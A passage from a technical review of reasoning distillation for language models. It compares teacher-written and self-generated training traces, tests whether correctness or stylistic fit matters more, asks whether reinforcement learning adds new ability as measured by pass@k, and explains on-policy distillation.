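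So either perplexity is a poor measure of fit or the paraphrasing helped in some other way. A 27-billion-parameter model may clarify a step despite its instructions. Paraphrasing also gives solutions by many authors a more uniform style, which Du and colleagues had suspected was important. The result supports rewording human solutions, but why rewording works remains largely unclear.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) replaces the teacher's reasoning traces but keeps its final answers. The teacher data were 5,000 examples of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 working as a coding agent, and the student was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Wang first trained another Qwen model, the generator, on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's family. Given a conversation and its answer, the generator learned to write the reasoning between them. A second model, the critic,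 learned to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two models then trained against each other for five rounds. Finally, the generator wrote new Qwen-style traces for Fable 5's answers.

Wang trained five students and tested them on two sets of programming problems (percent correct):

| Reasoning trace | Answer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
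| Generated in Qwen's style | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Generated by an earlier method | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Generated in Qwen's style | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2 | 60.1 |

The first two rows differ only in the traces, and the student did better with the generated ones. But the third row is hard to explain by fit alone. The generator learned to copy Qwen3.8-Max's real traces, so those should fit the student at least as well as the copies. Yet the student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's real traces and answers scored 21 and 35 points lower than the one trained on Fable 5's answers with Qwen-style traces. Wang concludes that the teacher's ability limits how well the student can do, and that style affects how close the student gets to that limit.

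The evidence is thin. Wang, who offers such traces as a service, trained each student only once, and scores moved a lot during training. The student trained on Fable 5's own traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% on HumanEval+, then recovered to 64.6%, and at one checkpoint it was ten points ahead of the student trained on the generated traces. The final gap on that test is only six problems. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the student trained on the generated traces scored higher at all five checkpoints. Wang didn't measure perplexity. The generator also knew the answer in advance, so its traces may also have been more direct than a real search.

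### Training on wrong answers

If fit mattered more than correctness, familiar text with mistakes in it should teach better than correct text in an unfamiliar style. Chandra and colleagues tested this by having the 27-billion-parameter Gemma teacher solve each training problem 64 times. From these attempts they picked one solution that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. They trained students on each set and on the human solutions. Scores in percent included these:

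| Test | Student | Human solutions | Teacher's, wrong answers | Teacher's, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none exist | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | none exist | 21 | 38 |

On MATH and GSM8K, training on solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human solutions, but the human baseline was weak. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH-500 after training on human solutions, the same as it scored untrained with four worked examples in its prompt. The GSM8K results come from only 594 solutions of each kind, because the teacher rarely got those problems wrong. The problems it did get wrong were probably harder than the random sample used for the right answers, which alone could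 explain why training on wrong answers worked slightly better than training on right ones.

The final answer is also a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed solutions was for a problem that asks how many ways someone can choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The teacher split the count into three cases of three combinations each, counting some combinations twice and missing others, but still reached the correct total of nine.

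The result is very different on Countdown, where the student must combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make a target number. Chandra and colleagues found that right answers were about twice as useful as wrong ones for all three students they tried. The same teacher wrote both sets in the same style, so fit can't explain the gap. A nearly correct solution is of little use in this task, since a single wrong operation misses the target.

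To test bad reasoning as opposed to bad answers, the researchers asked the teacher for thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with its correct solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result:

| Share of flawed solutions | Starting loss per token | MATH-500, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14 |
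| 75% | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8 |
| Human solutions, for comparison | 0.86 | 17 |

The flawed solutions fit the student almost exactly as well as the correct ones, but training on them instead lowered accuracy from 23% to 8%. Good fit made up for a quarter of the solutions being flawed, but when half were flawed, the student did worse than with human solutions that fit it much less well. This is the clearest result against putting fit ahead of correctness.

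Students trained on long traces seem to tolerate more errors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview and damaged them in various ways before training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Scores are averages over four mathematics tests, in percent:

| Training traces | Average |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 |
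| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| "Wait", "but" and similar wording removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| Irrelevant steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training depends on the structure of a trace and hardly at all on the content of individual steps. By structure they mean the order of trying an idea, checking it, and going back. The shuffled and deleted versions support this. Shuffling left every step intact but removed the whole benefit of training. Training only on the written-up solutions, which were correct and explained step by step, made the student worse than it was before. Like those write-ups, human solutions leave out the search.

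The result for digits is weaker evidence than it seems. If a program replaces 70% of digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% it leaves alone plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The right digit is therefore still the most probable, and a student that picks the most probable token will often write correct arithmetic. Once the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely, and the score falls to 2.7%. The experiment shows that students can average out random errors, but not that they can learn from consistently wrong steps like those in Chandra and colleagues' flawed solutions.

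The same tolerance may explain why checking a teacher's answers sometimes doesn't help. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which compared many ways of building a reasoning dataset, trained students on 31,600 teacher solutions per experiment. For mathematics problems, students trained only on solutions that a GPT model had verified averaged 61.4% on mathematics tests, while students trained on a random selection of the same size averaged 64.8%. Verification probably removed some of the harder problems along with the errors. When a strong teacher's mistakes are scattered, losing those problems can hurt the student more than removing the errors helps.

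### When a stronger teacher is worse

*OpenThoughts* also compared its usual teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ is weaker than R1 on the project's benchmarks, but students trained on its solutions to mathematics problems averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for students trained on R1's and 49.0% for those trained on Phi-4's. Students trained on solutions to programming problems averaged 29.5% on programming tests with QwQ as the teacher, 27.2% with R1, and 0.5% with Phi-4.

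*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* found the same thing in a wider comparison. It had 11 teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students separately on each teacher's traces. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.0% on four tests after training on QwQ-32B's traces, 51.8% after training on those of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 47.3% after training on R1's. It reached only 40.7% with traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although that model was slightly more accurate than QwQ on the same tests (88.3% against 85.2%). Shared model family partly explains these results, since most of the students and the better small teachers were Qwen models, and the researchers suspect that unfamiliar patterns of reasoning are harder to learn. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus was the worst teacher for every student, including the Llama one, so some traces seem to be poor training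 text for any student.

The size of the student matters too. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students of different sizes on solutions to MATH problems and averaged their scores over five mathematics tests. They compared long traces from a reasoning model with short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared solutions from two ordinary models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. In each comparison, the students trained only on problems that both teachers had solved, so the stronger teacher had no advantage from covering more problems.

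| Student (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | Long traces | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. The two smallest also did slightly better with the small teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student's answers averaged about 580 tokens after training on short solutions and nearly 3,400 after training on long traces. In one example, the student trained on long traces kept repeating thoughts and never stopped.

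In the 3-billion row, the small teacher is the same model as the student, so its rationales are self-generated. Trained on problems that both teachers could solve, this student scored 39.4% with its own solutions and 39.7% with those of a model 24 times larger. But the 7-billion student scored 6.6 points higher with the larger model's solutions than with the 3-billion model's, and the 32-billion student scored 6.5 points higher. If fit were decisive, the 3-billion model's solutions should not have been so much worse for these larger students, which belong to the same family.

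Small models can learn from long traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from R1's, though with more than 100 times as many examples as here. Li, Yue and colleagues also found a much smaller gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had extra training in mathematics. They suspect that small general-purpose models lack the knowledge to follow a strong reasoner's steps. A developer with a few thousand examples for a small student should probably still start with short traces.

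### Why the best-fitting text teaches nothing

The fit argument breaks down if taken to its end. The text that fits a student best is its own, and a student that trains on its own text without any check has nothing to learn from it. For one question x, the expected gradient from fine-tuning on unfiltered samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

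When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the updates cancel on average, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one and raising some lowers others. Self-training works because the answer filter removes wrong solutions, so the updates no longer cancel. The new information comes from the filter, so correctness matters more for self-generated rationales than for any other kind. On ECQA, where the filter was weak, Ren and colleagues' student model learned less from its own explanations than from human ones.

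Choosing teacher traces for low perplexity has a milder form of the same problem, because it favours traces that repeat what the student would have written anyway. It also favours certain styles. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) found that long-winded, repetitive answers get low perplexity even when the student would almost never write that way, because each repeated phrase is easy to predict.

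Their remedy is self-aligned perplexity. The developer puts the student's own answer to a different question in the prompt as an example of style, then measures the perplexity of the candidate text. This makes a candidate that departs from the student's style less probable. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B reached 62.7% with step-by-step solutions and 59.2% with Claude's ordinary ones. Plain perplexity was lower for Claude's ordinary solutions (1.96 against 2.09), but self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step solutions (2.26 against 2.45), which had given the higher accuracy.

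Choosing a method of generating training data by how well its style fits the student helps a little. Across three students and a range of reasoning, reading and programming tasks, the methods chosen this way averaged 64.19%, compared with 62.97% across all methods and about 63.5% for always using the best single method. The rule needs only about 50 sample answers per method, but its gain of 0.66 points over the best single method suggests that style accounts for a small part of what makes training text useful.

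*The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, 2025) reports that choosing the traces to which the student assigns the highest probability works when they all come from one teacher, but fails for long traces from several teachers. The paper instead scores each step using only a few preceding sentences as context, on the theory that students learn by recombining familiar steps. This improved accuracy in the paper's own experiments on mathematics, programming and science. In the comparison of 55 pairs, however, a local score of this kind predicted students' results hardly better than the ordinary score.

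That comparison also produced a measure that tries to capture fit and novelty together. For each token in a trace, it uses the token's surprisal (its negative log-probability under the student) and its rank (1 if the student considers it the most probable next token, 2 for the next, and so on):

$$\text{rank–surprisal ratio}=\frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\,100)}{\sum_t -\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

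A lower ratio of rank to surprisal is better. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a surprisal of only 0.11, so its ratio taken alone is about 9.5. A token with probability 0.001 and rank 50 has a ratio of about 7.2, and one with probability 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of 0.87. Traces therefore score better when they are full of tokens that the student would not usually choose but still ranks near the top.

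The researchers checked how well various measures predicted which teacher's traces would work best for a given student. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and 0 when it is unrelated. The averages over the five students were:

| Measure | Correlation with the student's results |
|---|---|
| Teacher's size | 0.01 |
| Teacher's own accuracy on the tests | 0.23 |
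| Share of the traces with a right answer | 0.33 |
| Average surprisal under the student | 0.49 |
| Average rank under the student | 0.59 |
| Quality score based on word frequencies | 0.65 |
| Rank–surprisal ratio | 0.86 |

Plain fit was a better predictor than teacher strength or correctness, but not a good one. A score that counts certain words and ignores the student did better. The 0.86 correlation is probably somewhat too high, since each correlation is based on only 11 teachers and depends on details of the formula. Capping the rank at 50 instead of 100 lowers it to 0.70. The low correlation for correctness also applies only to traces from capable reasoning models, none of which wrote anything like Chandra and colleagues' invented formulas.

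The ratio also worked for choosing training data. For each problem, the researchers picked one trace from a set of 33, three per teacher. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% with random picks, 46.4% with the lowest surprisal, and 53.2% with the lowest ratio. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were 70.2%, 73.4% and 78.6%. Choosing for fit alone added about one to three points over random selection, and including novelty added about another five to seven.

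Results outside mathematics are more favourable to plain perplexity. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained small Qwen students to summarize court opinions. Summaries by Qwen3-14B were better training text than those by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini or by legal experts, and this ranking matched the summaries' perplexity under the students. Summarizing may depend more on style than solving a problem does. A student also has less need to discover steps it would not have thought of.

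### How to balance the three

A strong teacher supplies correct solutions and methods that the student lacks, and fit then helps a developer decide which version of them to use. The effect sizes support putting content before fit. Changing the wording or the traces while keeping the content roughly fixed usually made a difference of 3 to 8 points. Replacing sound reasoning with well-fitting nonsense lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 15 points, and wrong answers on Countdown lowered it by 20.

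Mixing the student's own solutions with a teacher's can work better than using either alone. Li, Yue and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter student on four parts its own solutions to one part solutions from the 72-billion-parameter teacher. It averaged 45.8%, compared with 39.4% when trained only on its own solutions and 39.7% when trained only on the teacher's. About two thirds of the gain over its own solutions alone comes from eight problems on two small contest exams, but its score on MATH also rose, from 60.3% to 65.8%. This ratio worked best of those they tried.

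Several methods from 2026 are designed to strike the same balance within each solution. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, the teacher proposes several correct traces and the developer keeps those that the student could plausibly have produced step by step. *Learning What to Imitate* blends the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities while writing a trace, much as DAIL did with a student and a copy of that student that could see the expert's solution. *Beyond Imitation* replaces perplexity with a measure of how often the student can finish the problem after seeing the first part of a correct trace.

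That test comes closest to what fit is supposed to measure, since a student can assign a text high probability without being able to use it. In on-policy distillation, *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that a student's probabilities could stay close to its teacher's while its accuracy fell.

A capable teacher's solutions are the best starting point on problems that the student often fails, and a small trial with two or three teachers is a better guide to choosing one than their benchmark scores. The student's own solutions are a reasonable substitute on problems it can already solve, provided the developer checks them strictly. Correct human solutions are worth rewording before use, preferably by the student if it can avoid introducing errors. Mistral-7B managed this for 91% of the ECQA explanations but only 24% of the algebra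 solutions.

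## Whether a teacher adds new ability or brings out what the student already has

A teacher's rationales can enable a student to solve problems it never could before, or make it reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Either effect could explain the 25-point lead on the AIME of the student DeepSeek trained on R1's rationales, because that score counts one answer per problem.

Suppose that model A solves 40% of the problems in a test every time and never solves the rest. Model B can solve 80% of them, but each attempt succeeds only 30% of the time. A's pass@k is 40% for every k, and B's is

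$$0.8\times(1-0.7^k)$$

With one attempt per problem, A solves 40% of the problems and B solves 24%. With two attempts, B is slightly ahead at 41%, and with 16 it reaches about 80%. If A were B after further training, that training would have raised pass@1 by 16 points but halved the number of problems the model could solve given enough attempts.

A large k therefore comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all, though not perfectly. Over hundreds of attempts, a model can reach some right answers by luck. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, so "unsolvable" can only mean unsolved in a given number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 1 in 13 chance of failing 256 times in a row.

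### Base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The main mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Their reinforcement learning used problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers.

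On every mathematics benchmark, the trained version did better with one attempt, but the base model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The same pattern appeared on programming tests, where a lucky guess almost never passes.

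Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones (percent solved):

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
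| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 on new problems and lowered pass@256 only a little. The next 300 raised pass@1 by about three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. This loss isn't inevitable, since three of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended with a slightly higher pass@256 on the new problems than the base model had.

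By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek trained on R1's samples beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it already had, while a teacher can supply new ones. They contrast language models with programs that learned Go from scratch and kept improving. A language model has vastly more possible continuations to choose from than a Go program has moves, so it has to start from the patterns it learned in pretraining. Attempts that stray far from those patterns are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, which pushes the model back towards them.

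The comparison was as uneven as DeepSeek's own, though, since R1's samples covered far more material than the other student had practised on.

### Lucky guesses, long training and overtraining

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that when k is large, a model has enough attempts to reach the right answer by guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems the base model solved. They found a sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on the AIME. Those samples are too small to establish how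 much guessing raises scores at large k.

Others thought that the training had been too short. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time and reported that this expanded what the model could solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with at least 1,024 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of those 48 were in mathematics.

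On one graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed. On a leg-counting puzzle, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. Long training did add some ability, but the model lost more than it gained.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why both happen at once. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the rate at which pass@k rises with p is

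$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Training on a problem barely raises its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, unless the model rarely solves it. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of virtually 100%. More training on it can't raise that score, but it does keep narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. In one experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

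They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The usual group average gives such problems no weight, so they instead had each failure lower the probability of the text that led to it, leaving more for other approaches. This lifted pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their finished method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems, and stayed within half a point of the base model on the other three tests. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came from avoiding losses. However, Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary training did let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. This gain didn't show in the overall score because the trained model failed a larger number of problems that the base model had solved.

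### What the model has seen before

It is hard to establish that an ability is new, because nobody outside the companies that train public models knows exactly what data was used in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems that took two to ten operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

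Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of those lengths but never pass@128. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems, including ones with 15 to 20 operations that it had almost never solved. The benefit disappeared when the practice problems were too hard for the model. If this carries over to large models, new ability should be hardest to find in the school and contest mathematics that Yue and colleagues used, because pretraining covers it heavily.

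In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which solution methods a model was trained on. In problems that used an unfamiliar number system, the model had to find either the result of a series of operations or the unknown starting number. Such problems can be solved by working forward through the operations or backward from the result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture of both, and every version scored about 80%. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model trained on both methods scored at least 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%.

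Reinforcement learning taught the first model to choose the right method for each problem, but it never produced a method missing from the solutions. This is a strong argument for outside rationales, although it comes from one small model and an artificial task. It also shows that a score measured right after fine-tuning may not reflect what the rationales contributed. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports something similar for models that operate a computer through typed commands. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples and on a diverse set gave comparable scores, but the model trained on the diverse set scored much higher after reinforcement learning.

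A model can still combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that a model trained only by reinforcement learning on Countdown also solved versions with more numbers and with arrangements of operations absent from its training. Whether that counts as new ability depends partly on the definition, since every operation was already familiar.

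### What a teacher's traces add

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for using a teacher. The range of problems a model can solve grows only if correct solutions gain probability overall, and distillation can cause this by changing which solutions are available to the model.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of about 103,000 mathematics problems twice, once by fine-tuning on solutions and once by reinforcement learning. Using the same problems makes their comparison more even than Yue and colleagues'. Fine-tuning kept or raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, on all six tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model scored higher than the fine-tuned model with one attempt (41% to 36%) but lower with 256 (55% to 67%).

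Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, asked what in a teacher's traces increases a student's capability. They measure capability by pass@k at a large k, and accuracy by pass@1. They suspected that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples had given its students mathematical knowledge as well as a way of reasoning, so they trained a student that could get only the way of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted each MATH training problem 256 times, and the researchers discarded every problem it never solved. They then trained it on up to four correct QwQ-32B traces for each remaining problem.

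The student trained only on solvable problems raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but its capability didn't improve, since the base model caught up when given enough attempts. DeepSeek's student, which started from the same base model, solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model. Doubling the base model's attempts didn't raise its score. Of the 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the first student could no longer solve seven, while DeepSeek's could no longer solve two.

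Kim and colleagues conclude that a teacher adds capability only when it brings new knowledge, but their experiment doesn't isolate knowledge. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 samples and theirs on at most 30,000, and the teachers and problems differed too. The results also fit the simpler explanation that a student learns to solve new problems from reasoning traces for problems it couldn't solve, whether those traces contain facts or methods.

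Results from small training sets suggest that the teacher mostly brings out ability the student already has. Du and colleagues' student learned a good deal from only 20 traces, and *BoundaryEvo* (2026) reports strong results from 1,000 traces chosen to match the limits of the student's ability. With so few traces, the teacher must mostly have shown the student a way of working, but that could also let the student solve new problems. For example, a student that learns to check its result and start again may solve a problem on which it had always stopped at the first wrong answer.

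Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured how many attempts, up to 256, a student needed to solve each problem. A teacher then wrote traces for only 20 problems: ten that the student first solved after about 32 attempts and ten that lay just beyond its limit. The researchers fine-tuned the student on these traces, applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the procedure twice on new problems.

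Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. About 60 traces are too few to convey much knowledge, so the gain is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' conclusion. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues removed the kind of problem that Cai and colleagues sought out. The traces may not account for the whole gain, because the method also changed which problems the student practised on during reinforcement learning.

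A developer who wants a teacher to add new ability should train the student on the teacher's traces for problems at or just beyond the student's limit. Traces for problems the student can already solve some of the time will mainly make the student more reliable.

### Whether the teacher's level caps the student

A student that only imitates its teacher should approach the teacher's score but not exceed it. Kim and colleagues saw this when they trained a base model on correct answers from a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. The student scored 74.2% on MATH-500, just below the teacher's 74.8%. Training the base model on its own correct answers raised its score only from 62.6% to 63.4%, so the teacher's answers contained something missing from the base model's own.

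Filtering the teacher's solutions by their answers raises the cap on the student's accuracy. Suppose model B from the example above is the teacher. It gets 24% of the problems right on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts at each problem and a filter, it supplies correct solutions to about 80% of them. A student that learned all of these would be far more accurate than B. The cap is then closer to the teacher's pass@k than to its pass@1. Training the student for a single task also helps. Ho and colleagues' student had both advantages and beat its teacher at tracking shuffled objects.

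Reinforcement learning after imitation in principle removes the limit the teacher sets, because the reward depends on an automatic check. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, the solutions used for fine-tuning had at most five steps. The student that had seen both methods went on to solve at least 95% of problems with six to nine steps.

A weaker model can also outperform a stronger one without any training. *Learning by Doing* (2026) turned successful runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 into written instructions and put them in other models' prompts. On a benchmark of 625 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 56.8% to 58.3% with the instructions, compared with 52.8% for Opus 5.5 without them. Opus 5.5 attempted each task once, so its score has a standard error of about two points, but the weaker model also improved on tasks that its teacher had failed. Using only verified successes probably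 helped here too.

### When there is no stronger teacher

The best scores have kept rising, with OpenAI's models going from about 9% on the 2024 AIME to 97% on the 2026 one. Distillation can spread an advance to other models, but it can't explain how the first model made it, because that model had no stronger one to copy.

The developer of such a model can still use larger base models, human solutions and, as with R1-Zero, the model's own attempts. According to Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning on those attempts needs problems that the model solves only occasionally, and the developer has to replace these as the model improves. They suggest retesting the model periodically to find which problems now qualify.

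*Composition-RL* (February 2026) makes harder problems by linking two existing ones, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. The final answer can still be checked, and nobody has to write a solution. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% for one trained on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58.5% to 78.4%. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with many more attempts.

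Training on each skill separately seems to be less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well through reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that required combining two of them.

*KARL* (March 2026) reports results on search tasks, where a model looks things up over many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the model did better with two attempts than its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with 16. The gain therefore extends beyond first answers, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking the trained one with more. In Yue and colleagues' results, base models often did so only after hundreds of attempts.

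Such crossovers still occur. In *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores correspond to solving 20 and 19 of 30 problems, so the drop may reflect a single problem.

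## Teacher feedback on the student's own attempts

The choice between a teacher's rationales and the student's own determines both who writes the training text and who judges it. Developers can also make these decisions separately by having the student write its own solutions, as in self-training, while a stronger model scores them token by token.

| Method | Who writes | Who judges | What the student learns from |
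|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on outside solutions | A person or a teacher | An answer filter, if anything | Every token, as a target to copy |
| Self-training and reinforcement learning | The student | An automatic check | One verdict on the whole solution |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A teacher | A score for each token |
| Privileged self-distillation | The student | A copy of the student with a solution or feedback in its prompt | A score for each token |

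In some methods, the student and teacher both contribute to the rationale. For example, GPT-4 corrected Mistral's attempts with as few changes as possible. The methods in the last two rows of the table came into use for training reasoning models more recently, and they have spread fast. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use on-policy distillation.

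### How on-policy distillation works

One training step goes as follows.

1. The student samples a solution to a problem, as it would in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher processes the problem and the student's text in a single pass, which gives the teacher's probability for every token that the student wrote. The teacher writes nothing.
3. For each token, the program takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. This is the token's signal.
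4. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

Suppose the student in the muffin example writes "16 muffins are left". It gave the word "left" a probability of 0.6, but the teacher gives it 0.1. The signal is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, so the word becomes less likely in that position. An answer filter would have missed this mistake. If the teacher had given the word a probability of 0.9, the signal would have been ln(0.9/0.6) = +0.41.

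The quantity that these steps reduce is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student π_θ to the teacher π_T:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

The reverse KL divergence is zero when the student and teacher give the same probabilities at every point in the student's text. "Reverse" means that the average is over text the student writes. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions averages over the teacher's text instead, which pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might write. With the reverse form, the student can settle on one of the teacher's ways of continuing.

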